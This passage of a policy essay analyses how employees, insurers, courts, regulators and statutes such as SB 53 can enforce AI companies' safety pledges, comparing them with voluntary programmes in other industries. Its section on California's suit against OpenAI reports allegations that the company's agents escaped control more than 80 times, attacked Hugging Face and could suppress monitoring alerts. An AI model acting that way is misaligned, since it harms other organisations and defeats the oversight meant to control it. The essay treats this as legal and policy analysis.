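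Domestic groups play a similar role in enforcing treaties. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai argued in 2005 that a government's compliance depends partly on how much these groups know about its conduct and how many votes they can influence. Exporters, for example, notice when a trade agreement is in danger and lobby to save it. AI company staff know far more about their employer's conduct than most citizens know about their government's, but the company can dismiss them or bind them to secrecy, and they cannot vote the management out.

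Exporters profit when a government keeps a trade agreement, whereas employees who own shares often profit from an early launch. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. That averages about $44 million each, or about $17 million for non-founders if the total includes the founders' stakes. A delay that cut the share price by 10 percent would cost the average employee between $1.7 million and $4.4 million on paper. Most employees probably own much less than the average, and wealth can also make it easier to resign.

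Automation may further weaken employees as enforcers. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If fewer people do this work, fewer can notice a breach, and losing them hurts the company less.

### Insurers

An insurer could penalize a company for breaking a pledge by making compliance with the company's safety framework a condition of cover. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists the usual tools. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor them, make them bear part of each loss, and refuse claims from those who break the terms. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules.

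Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard, which is most likely where other pressures on the company are weak. Liability, for example, is a weak pressure when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose that a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 trillion, so its expected loss is only $20 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion to remove the risk, even though that is half the expected damage. An insurer that covered the full damage would charge at least $100 billion for the policy, so the company would save money by removing the risk.

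Finding an insurer that could pay is difficult. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". Policies typically exclude such risks, and Trout doesn't expect insurers to start covering them unless governments intervene. He proposes a law requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The law would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through insurers they own.

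A mutual insurer would give rivals a safer way to punish each other than dropping their own safeguards. Members would help pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to watch each other, and they could vote to raise a careless member's premium. But past insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged customers to treat requirements as a formality and hide information. A mutual's members would also be competitors with an interest in lenient rules. So far, no insurer is known to have penalised a developer for breaking a safety pledge.

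### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

Corporate emissions targets offer better evidence, because they involve many more companies and promises with a number and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025, *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*) studied 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used companies' reports to CDP, the largest database of corporate climate disclosures, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered either most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought.

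By 2021, 633 companies (61 percent) had reached their targets and 88 (8 percent) had reported missing them. The other 320 (31 percent) had stopped reporting on their targets without disclosing the results. Finland's national airline, Finnair, did this and set two new targets for later years, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

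Among companies that reported results, 88 percent succeeded. Some of the companies that did not report an outcome had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. But among the targets with unreported outcomes that researchers could check against emissions data, 63 percent would have failed. If that share held for all 320 such targets, the total number of failures would be about 290, more than three times the number reported.

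The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, trading, media sentiment, shareholder proposals or the scores of environmental rating agencies. Announcing a target had improved media sentiment and the scores, but had not raised the share price. A company could therefore get better coverage and ratings by announcing a target and face almost no penalty for missing it.

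The researchers checked other explanations for the lack of reaction, including that investors had already responded to earlier progress reports, that the missed targets were unusually ambitious and that people excused failures during the pandemic. None accounted for it. The sample is not typical of business, because the companies had chosen to set targets and were larger and greener than others in the database. Later adopters tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some may have seen that companies faced no consequences for missing a target.

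Media coverage did seem to matter. Companies whose emissions received more of it reached their targets more often and dropped them silently less often. Two of the three failures in the news, at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, made headlines. From the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares fell by 4.2 and 5.8 percent relative to what the researchers expected. Both companies also faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to show that the headlines caused the falls. If they did, investors punished companies that admitted failure but not those that hid it.

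Frontier developers are few and the press watches them closely, so their failures should attract more attention than those of a typical company in the study. But their promises are usually vaguer than an emissions target, so reporters may be unable to tell whether a company has broken one. Companies can also drop AI pledges before breaking them, as many did with climate targets.

### How deep a pledge these audiences can support

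The FedEx and Kraft Heinz figures allow a rough estimate of how much an audience's attention adds to the penalty for breaking a pledge. If a company worth $1.75 trillion, like Anthropic after its first day of trading, lost 5 percent of its value whenever the public learned of a broken pledge, each loss would be about $88 billion, more than a year of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the public learned of only three breaches in 88, as in the climate study, the expected loss per breach would be about $3 billion, or roughly sixteen days of revenue. In the earlier models, the cost of keeping a pledge grows with the square of its depth, so the penalty when every breach becomes public, 29 times as large, could protect a pledge a little over five times as deep.

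Two falls in share price are too few to give a reliable figure, and a lower share price doesn't reduce the company's cash. But the calculation shows how much depends on whether anyone notices a broken pledge. It also assumes that people who notice will care, yet the eight companies that signed the Seoul commitments and never published a framework have not visibly lost customers or investors over it.

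| Promise | Who would notice a breach | Who has a reason to punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect customers' data and keep the product reliable | Customers | Customers, by leaving |
| Publish a framework or report by a set date | Anyone who looks | Few people, unless the press takes it up |
| Test thoroughly and guard model weights | Employees and embedded evaluators | Employees, and insurers if they covered the damage |
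| Hold back a profitable model | Employees | Some employees; many customers, investors and other employees gain from the launch |

These audiences can support a fairly deep promise to customers and a shallow promise to publish. Employees may be able to support a moderately deep promise about testing, as long as the company needs them and they can speak. A promise to hold back a model is the hardest to support, because the people with the most power over the company often want it released. Index funds and a catastrophe insurer would have more to lose if the model caused harm, but no index fund is known to have acted on that interest, and the insurer Trout proposes doesn't exist.

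## Courts and regulators as enforcers

A state can usually refuse to appear before an international court, but OpenAI can't refuse a summons from a San Francisco court. This is the strongest reason to think that the depth critique applies less to companies than to states. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the depth of a treaty is limited by how severely the parties can punish each other, and the worst they can do is stop cooperating. A government can fine a company, take its profits or order it to change how it works. It could therefore enforce much deeper promises, provided that some law penalizes breaking them.

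The joint pledges are not laws, so courts and regulators can enforce them only indirectly, through general rules against misleading the public or carelessly causing harm, or through newer statutes that require companies to follow their own safety frameworks.

### Broken pledges as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement of 1983, the FTC set out what it must show to prove deception:

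- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
- Those consumers were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone.

Shortly after the White House announced the July 2023 commitments, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce them under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Senior executives had affirmed the commitments in public, and several companies had repeated them on their websites. The FTC had also brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, programmes that American companies joined voluntarily to receive personal data from Europe.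 *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, was more cautious and concluded only that breaking the commitments could expose a company to Section 5.

The FTC has at least once punished a company for breaking a voluntary industry code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, including a charge that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising association's code. The payment equalled about four hours of Google's revenue that year.

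The FTC could demand money because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the agency can generally obtain only an order to stop, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about a month's revenue, for breaking the order. An AI company might therefore pay little in fines for its first broken pledge but much more for the next.

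Deception law is harder to apply to safety pledges than to privacy promises. Customers' indifference to safety tests makes them weak enforcers, and it could also help a company argue that its pledge was not material. The company would have to rebut the FTC's presumption that explicit claims and claims about safety are material.

Vague wording also protects a company, since a promise to "consider" a safeguard is hard to break. But according to Kelley Drye's article, the FTC judges the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, not on a contracts lawyer. That standard is more useful against a speech at the White House than against a technical framework that hardly any consumer has read. And a company that openly drops a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, has misled nobody about what it will do next.

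Deception law doesn't apply to a company that has made no promises, but the FTC can still use its separate power over unfair practices if one of the company's practices causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC has not publicly brought a case over a broken AI safety pledge, but it is investigating AI companies. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed the inquiry described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the investigation had already been under way for months and that the agency did not say whether it had found any violations. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports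 that it wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of the companies' marketing materials. This combination suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

### California's case against OpenAI

California has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is partly about broken assurances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

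California's first claim against OpenAI is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second, which doesn't depend on any promise, is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

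This is the closest that any American authority has come to enforcing a frontier developer's safety assurances in court. It followed an internationally reported break-in at another company. No authority is known to have sued any of the eight Seoul signatories that have not published a framework. If that pattern continues, companies will mainly fear legal action over breaches that might lead to a visible accident.

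The size of the possible penalty is very uncertain. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would total $400,000, about three minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported in September.

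But a court could count violations differently. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual marketing communications as violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court decided that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

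Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order changes to the company's testing. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than the fines, because it could delay models until the company satisfies the court.

Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than money and relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a passage about uninsurable risk that Anthropic had filed two days before the suit. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct,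 which will be difficult for groups mainly concerned about a future catastrophe.

### Negligence and industry custom

A person harmed by an AI developer can sue for negligence even if the developer made no pledges. The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the harm. Pledges can affect what a court considers reasonable care, because courts look at what the industry normally does.

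The best-known American case on this point concerns two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. A radio forecast would have warned the crews, but their radios did not work. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found against the owners even though most tug companies didn't supply radios at all, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The tugboat rule limits the value of a shallow industry pledge as a defence. If the leading developers all promised a week of outside testing when a month was affordable and clearly safer, a company that tested for a week could cite the pledge, but a court might still find it negligent. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major lab faces the same problem, would be weak in a negligence case for the same reason.

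Pledges could also bind companies that never made them. If nearly all frontier developers let outsiders test a model before release, a claimant could point to this practice when suing a developer that didn't. Similarly, under customary international law, a practice that states generally follow because they consider it legally required can bind a state that signed no treaty about it. Courts would need evidence that companies follow the practice, though, and companies' patchy record on red-teaming under the White House commitments would not yet provide it.

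American courts often let claimants show that a company broke its internal policy, but they usually don't treat the policy as the legal standard of care, partly out of concern that companies would then write weaker policies or none. A lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on a company's own rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued for negligence, among other claims. Their suit alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm before he died.

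Negligence law also requires an injury. A company that skips a promised test but has no accident owes no damages, even if it was just lucky. If an accident does happen, the claimant must still prove that the test would have prevented it.

### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

New statutes avoid some of these difficulties by making a company's safety framework legally binding. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. The statute penalizes a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the attorney general does not have to show that anyone was misled or hurt.

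SB 53 also includes measures to help reveal breaches. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may die or suffer serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and employees can sue over retaliation. Employees are the most likely to know about a breach, so this protection may matter more than the reports.

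New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, whose signatories write their own safety frameworks and give the European Commission's AI Office each update.

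| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company can be fined for | Breaking its own framework, failing to publish or report, or making materially false statements about its compliance | Similar breaches | Breaching the Act's own duties, whether or not it signed the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
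| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

EU fines rise with a company's turnover, while the American maximums are the same for companies of any size. EU fines also penalize violations of the Act rather than of the company's own framework, so the Commission can find a framework too weak to meet the Act even if the company followed that framework fully.

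None of these regimes has yet produced a publicly known penalty against a frontier developer for breaking a safety framework. The first serious allegation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had violated the law in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards for the model's cybersecurity rating. But on page 29, as Gallagher points out, it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, rejected OpenAI's defence that the wording was ambiguous.

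SB 53 does not allow private suits for this kind of breach, so The Midas Project could only complain and wait. Bonta has not publicly acted on the allegation. The front page of his November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The new law may not have fitted the Hugging Face attack very well. Most of its categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack was a digital break-in. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law, so that developers would have to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI had just failed to prevent such conduct, and its request might be sincere, but the change would also impose the cost of the extra monitoring on its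 rivals.

### How deep a promise a fine can protect

The worked example in the section on rivals can show how much a fine buys. Suppose that no competitor, customer or employee punishes a breach, and that the company only has to consider an expected penalty P, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Keeping a pledge of depth d costs C·d², as before. The company keeps its word if C·d² ≤ P, which gives

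d ≤ √(P/C)

A depth of 1 means the fullest version of a pledge, such as holding back a major model until outside testers are satisfied. Suppose this would cost $1 billion. The figure is invented, but modest for a company with nearly $70 billion in annualised revenue, which takes in $1 billion in about five days.

| Expected penalty | Example | Deepest pledge that holds |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | SB 53's maximum for one violation, with a 10 percent chance of paying it | 1% |
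| $1 million | The same, if the company is certain to pay | 3% |
| $3 million | RAISE Act maximum for a repeat violation, certain | 5% |
| $150 million | EU maximum for a company with $50 billion in turnover, with a 10 percent chance | 39% |
| $250 million | 250 violations of SB 53 at the maximum, certain | 50% |
| $1 billion | Two-thirds of that EU maximum, certain | 100% |

The depth of pledge that a penalty can protect grows with the square root of the penalty, so a penalty a hundred times as large protects a pledge only ten times as deep. Small fines therefore protect more depth per dollar. A fine of $1 million protects a depth of 3 percent, while a depth of 50 percent requires $250 million.

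SB 53's maximum penalty is therefore far too small to make companies keep a demanding promise, unless a court counts many violations. Gallagher makes the same objection by comparing the $1 million with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time. But the cost of compliance is a more useful comparison than the company's value, because even a trillion-dollar company will obey a rule that costs $500,000 to follow if breaking it costs $1 million. The penalty may be enough to make companies publish reports on time.

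The calculation leaves out the other consequences of a lawsuit. The state can force a company to hand over documents, which makes customers and investors more likely to learn of a breach, and a court may order the company to end it. SB 53 might deter companies more than its fines alone would, but no public case has tested this yet.

### When a company writes the rule it can be fined for breaking

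In the formula, the depth of the pledge is fixed. Under SB 53 the company also writes the pledge, so a fine for breaking it gives the company a reason to promise less.

Suppose that a framework's depth is measured from 0 to 1. The framework earns goodwill worth $200 million multiplied by its depth, whether or not the company follows it, and following it costs $1 billion multiplied by the depth squared. If the penalty for a breach is certain but only $1 million, the company does best by announcing the deepest possible framework and ignoring it, which earns $199 million after the penalty. If the penalty is more than $190 million, the company does better to announce a framework with a depth of 0.1 and follow it, which earns $20 million in goodwill and costs $10 million.

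The larger fine makes the written framework a tenth as deep, but the company's real conduct improves from 0 to 0.1. A shallower text is therefore not always a bad result, since people can rely on what it says. But no fine can raise the depth above 0.1, because the company gains nothing further by promising more. A $10 billion fine would produce the same framework as a $200 million one. A legislature that wanted a depth of 0.5 would have to write that standard into law and back it with a penalty of at least $250 million.

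SB 53 lists topics that a developer's framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors. The developer has to describe its approach to each topic, but the law does not set a standard for how good the approach must be. The developer can also loosen the binding text without asking the state, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

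Gallagher recommends an independent standard-setter, but she also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, and licensed private regulators would compete to develop methods of achieving them. Companies would choose a regulator but would not write their own rules. They might choose the most lenient one, so the government would have to check the private regulators' results and withdraw licences when necessary.

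### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic offers a test of this incentive because it has both a voluntary safety framework and a legal one. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, who has compared the two, describes the legal document as much thinner.

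| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Written to satisfy SB 53 |
| What follows from a dangerous capability | Until February 2026, specified safeguards or a pause; since then, public risk reports and a delay only under certain conditions | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher |
| Record of changes | Old versions are public, with marked-up copies for most revisions | Four versions by July 2026, with a list of changes, but the first three texts are no longer available on its site, as Zhu found |

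Anthropic's documents at the end of 2025 fit this incentive. Its promise to pause was in the one that nobody could fine it for breaking, and the vaguer terms were in the one that the attorney general could enforce. Gallagher also concludes that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic follows its compliance framework would probably find that it does, because the framework is easy to follow.

A company may also have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. The law requires particular topics, while a company may want its own policy to include ideas it is still testing and expects to revise. A lawyer would advise almost any company to keep such ideas out of a binding text. The penalty is also small, so avoiding fines is unlikely to have been Anthropic's main motive, although it may have worried more about a public lawsuit or about claimants quoting the document in court. The evidence is one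 company and one critic's reading, so it supports the prediction but doesn't prove the motive.

Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The law would have allowed this even if that policy had been Anthropic's legal framework. It would have punished a breach of the old promise, but to remove the promise Anthropic would have needed only to publish the new text and a justification, and it published both at once.

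SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that told the public it followed its voluntary policy while secretly breaking it could violate SB 53, Section 5 and California's Unfair Competition Law.

### Regulators that forgive

The argument so far follows the enforcement school, which holds that a better law means a larger and more certain penalty. The managerial school's approach also works within a legal system. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz described a regulator and a firm as players who meet repeatedly. Because regulations are blunt, an inspector who enforces every one to the letter imposes costs that add little safety, and the firm responds by doing the minimum and hiring lawyers. Both do better if the firm makes an honest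 effort and the inspector overlooks technical breaches.

The firm and the regulator are each tempted to cheat on this arrangement. The firm can evade the rules while the regulator is lenient, and the regulator can demand ever more from a firm that is open with it. Scholz proposed that the regulator play tit for tat. It begins by cooperating, becomes strict as soon as the firm evades, and forgives the firm once it complies again.

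The standard textbook payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma can illustrate when this works. Say the company earns 3 per period if both cooperate, 5 if it evades a lenient regulator, 1 if it evades a strict one, and 0 if it complies fully under strict enforcement. Tit for tat keeps the company complying if its discount factor δ is at least two-thirds. In the earlier example of insecure companies, δ fell to 0.61, too low to meet this threshold, when a pledge depended on both companies surviving. A regulator will still exist next year, so only the company's own survival counts, and δ is 0.76, which is high enough. A company might therefore sustain cooperation with a government even if it could not with an insecure rival.

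Forgiveness matters because regulators can't always distinguish accidents from evasion. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such an accident in each period, and δ is 0.95. If the regulator responds with permanent strictness, the company can expect only 56 percent of the value of unbroken cooperation. If the regulator is strict for one period and then forgives a company that complies, the company can expect 91 percent, and deliberate evasion still leaves it slightly worse off than complying. Permanent strictness deters evasion more strongly, but an accident soon ends cooperation.

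OpenAI's dealings with California show how hard this is in practice. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, a tit-for-tat regulator would become strict, as he did. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports about the attack and dealt constructively with his office. Bonta now cites some of OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence against it, including its figure of more than 80 losses of control and its report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. If companies learn that openness mainly supplies material for lawsuits, they will disclose less, and regulators will know less about which accidents deserve forgiveness.

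A court could reduce this problem by lowering the penalty when a company discloses voluntarily. The EU already allows something similar, since the Commission must take into account a company's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine under the AI Act. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, which leaves a judge some room to penalize an honest mistake less than concealment.

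Scholz's strategy also fails if the regulator is unwilling to become strict. The federal government is ambivalent about enforcement. The FTC's chairman sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget described as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement to have a safety framework. A company that expects Congress to override SB 53 has less reason to build good relations with California.

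Bonta sued OpenAI even though California also has reasons to go easy on the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

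## What voluntary programmes in other industries show

The oldest AI safety frameworks date from 2023, so nobody yet knows how such promises hold up over a decade. Other industries made similar promises in the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers can compare the companies that joined with those that didn't, which treaty scholars mostly can't do with states. Almost every state joined the Montreal Protocol, for example, which left few outsiders to compare with its members. Many chemical companies and power utilities stayed out of their industry's programme, so a researcher can estimate the programme's depth by measuring how much more its members changed than similar non-members did.

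Studies can only estimate a voluntary programme's effect, because companies choose whether to join. A useless programme will look effective if the cleanest companies join, and a useful one may look useless if the dirtiest join to improve their image. Much of the disagreement between the studies is about how to correct for this.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the chemical industry rose from 40 to 58 percent. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes list more than 100 management practices but don't specify how much pollution a company must cut. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without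 Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

Each member graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the member's chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently fell short but had never done so.

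King and Lenox used data on the toxic releases that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including the three years before the programme began. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

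The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record. This test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left midway, but it showed no sign of a benefit either. Responsible Care expelled no members and apparently had no depth, which is what the depth critique predicts for a promise without penalties.

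But the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, and non-members sped up their cuts after 1990 while members kept to their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, non-members are a poor control group, because the programme affected them too.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to correct better for the fact that companies choose whether to join. A company joins as a whole, but its plants face different local pressures. If regulators in New Jersey give Dow a reason to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The paper uses such differences to compare 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to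 equivalent plants. In some versions of the test, their toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to the others, enough to cancel about a year of the normal decline. The version published in 2013 put the increase at about 16 percent.

In the uncorrected data, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. On these figures alone, the programme looks like a success.

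### What outside certification changed

The industry responded to its critics by tightening the programme. It told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

Two later studies tested this change by comparing members with non-members before and after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no measurable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

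These results cast doubt on the idea that audits alone will make pledges work. King had concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that impartial checking appears necessary for an effective programme. These results suggest it may not be enough. The auditors mostly checked whether a company had a proper management system, which a plant can have without cutting its emissions. Both studies could also have missed a small improvement, particularly in accidents, which are rare.

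The White House Accord's external auditors will do a similar check, because the Accord sets no limit on how often a model may escape a company's controls.

### ISO 14001

An older audit programme has a better record. In 1996 the International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. To be certified, a site must review its environmental practices, write a plan, name the people responsible and set up a way to correct problems, but it doesn't have to pollute less. Setting this up and paying for the first audit costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and auditors return every year.

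Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each of 3,709 American sites spent in breach of clean air laws. By the end of 2001, 151 of the sites had the ISO 14001 environmental management certificate. Because sites chose whether to join, they adjusted the comparison for how likely each site was to seek the certificate, given its size, emissions, inspections and past breaches. After this adjustment, certified sites spent about 7 percentage points less time in breach, or about 25 fewer days a year.

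That is a large effect when the average site was in breach only 11 or 12 percent of the time. The effect also depends heavily on the adjustment. Before adjustment, certified sites were in breach 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a gap of about four days a year. (These figures don't quite fit the study's average for all sites, which is also 11.4 percent.) The adjustment relies partly on the debatable assumption that a site's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more likely to join.

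If the estimate is right, the certificate had depth, since members did something they would not otherwise have done. But it only brought them closer to what the law already required. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that it would have worked under weaker regulation. They think the system that the certificate required helped sites that broke rules out of ignorance, while the audits discouraged those tempted to cut corners. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they also found that members polluted less on average.

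Two differences may explain why audits seemed to help here and not in Responsible Care. The ISO sites had asked for an audit, while the chemical trade association imposed one on all its members, including any that wanted only the label. The ISO study also measured legal compliance, while the Responsible Care study measured emissions. A site can fix a missing permit within weeks of an auditor noticing it, but cutting emissions may take a new production process.

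### Climate Challenge and its late joiners

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was considering limits with tradable credits. Electric utilities, which had the most to lose, offered a voluntary programme called Climate Challenge. Their trade associations signed an agreement with the Department of Energy in 1994, and each utility then wrote its own commitment. The department reviewed the utilities' reports but could not penalise them, and a utility could leave at any time. By 2000 there were 124 agreements, covering about 60 percent of the industry's 1990 output.

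*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared members with non-members among 132 utilities until the programme ended. Overall, it found no significant difference in how much the two groups cut their emissions, as had an earlier study of 50 large utilities over the first two years. But the utilities that joined at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995 cut emissions significantly more than non-members, while those that joined later did no better than non-members.

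The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, depended more on regulators, had closer ties to the trade association and had already invested in cleaner operations. The late joiners had invested much less and faced less political pressure, but staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on its list of the worst polluters partly because the utility hadn't joined.

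The same split appeared in the White House commitments of 2023, where the companies that signed in July scored higher than those that signed in September. Climate Challenge suggests another reason for the gap, which is that Washington was watching the first signatories most closely. In Responsible Care, however, King and Lenox found little difference between original and later members.

Depth in Climate Challenge therefore varied from member to member. All members made the same kind of promise, but signing seems to have been associated with a change in conduct only among utilities under pressure. The study can't show whether those utilities would have made the same cuts without signing.

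### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

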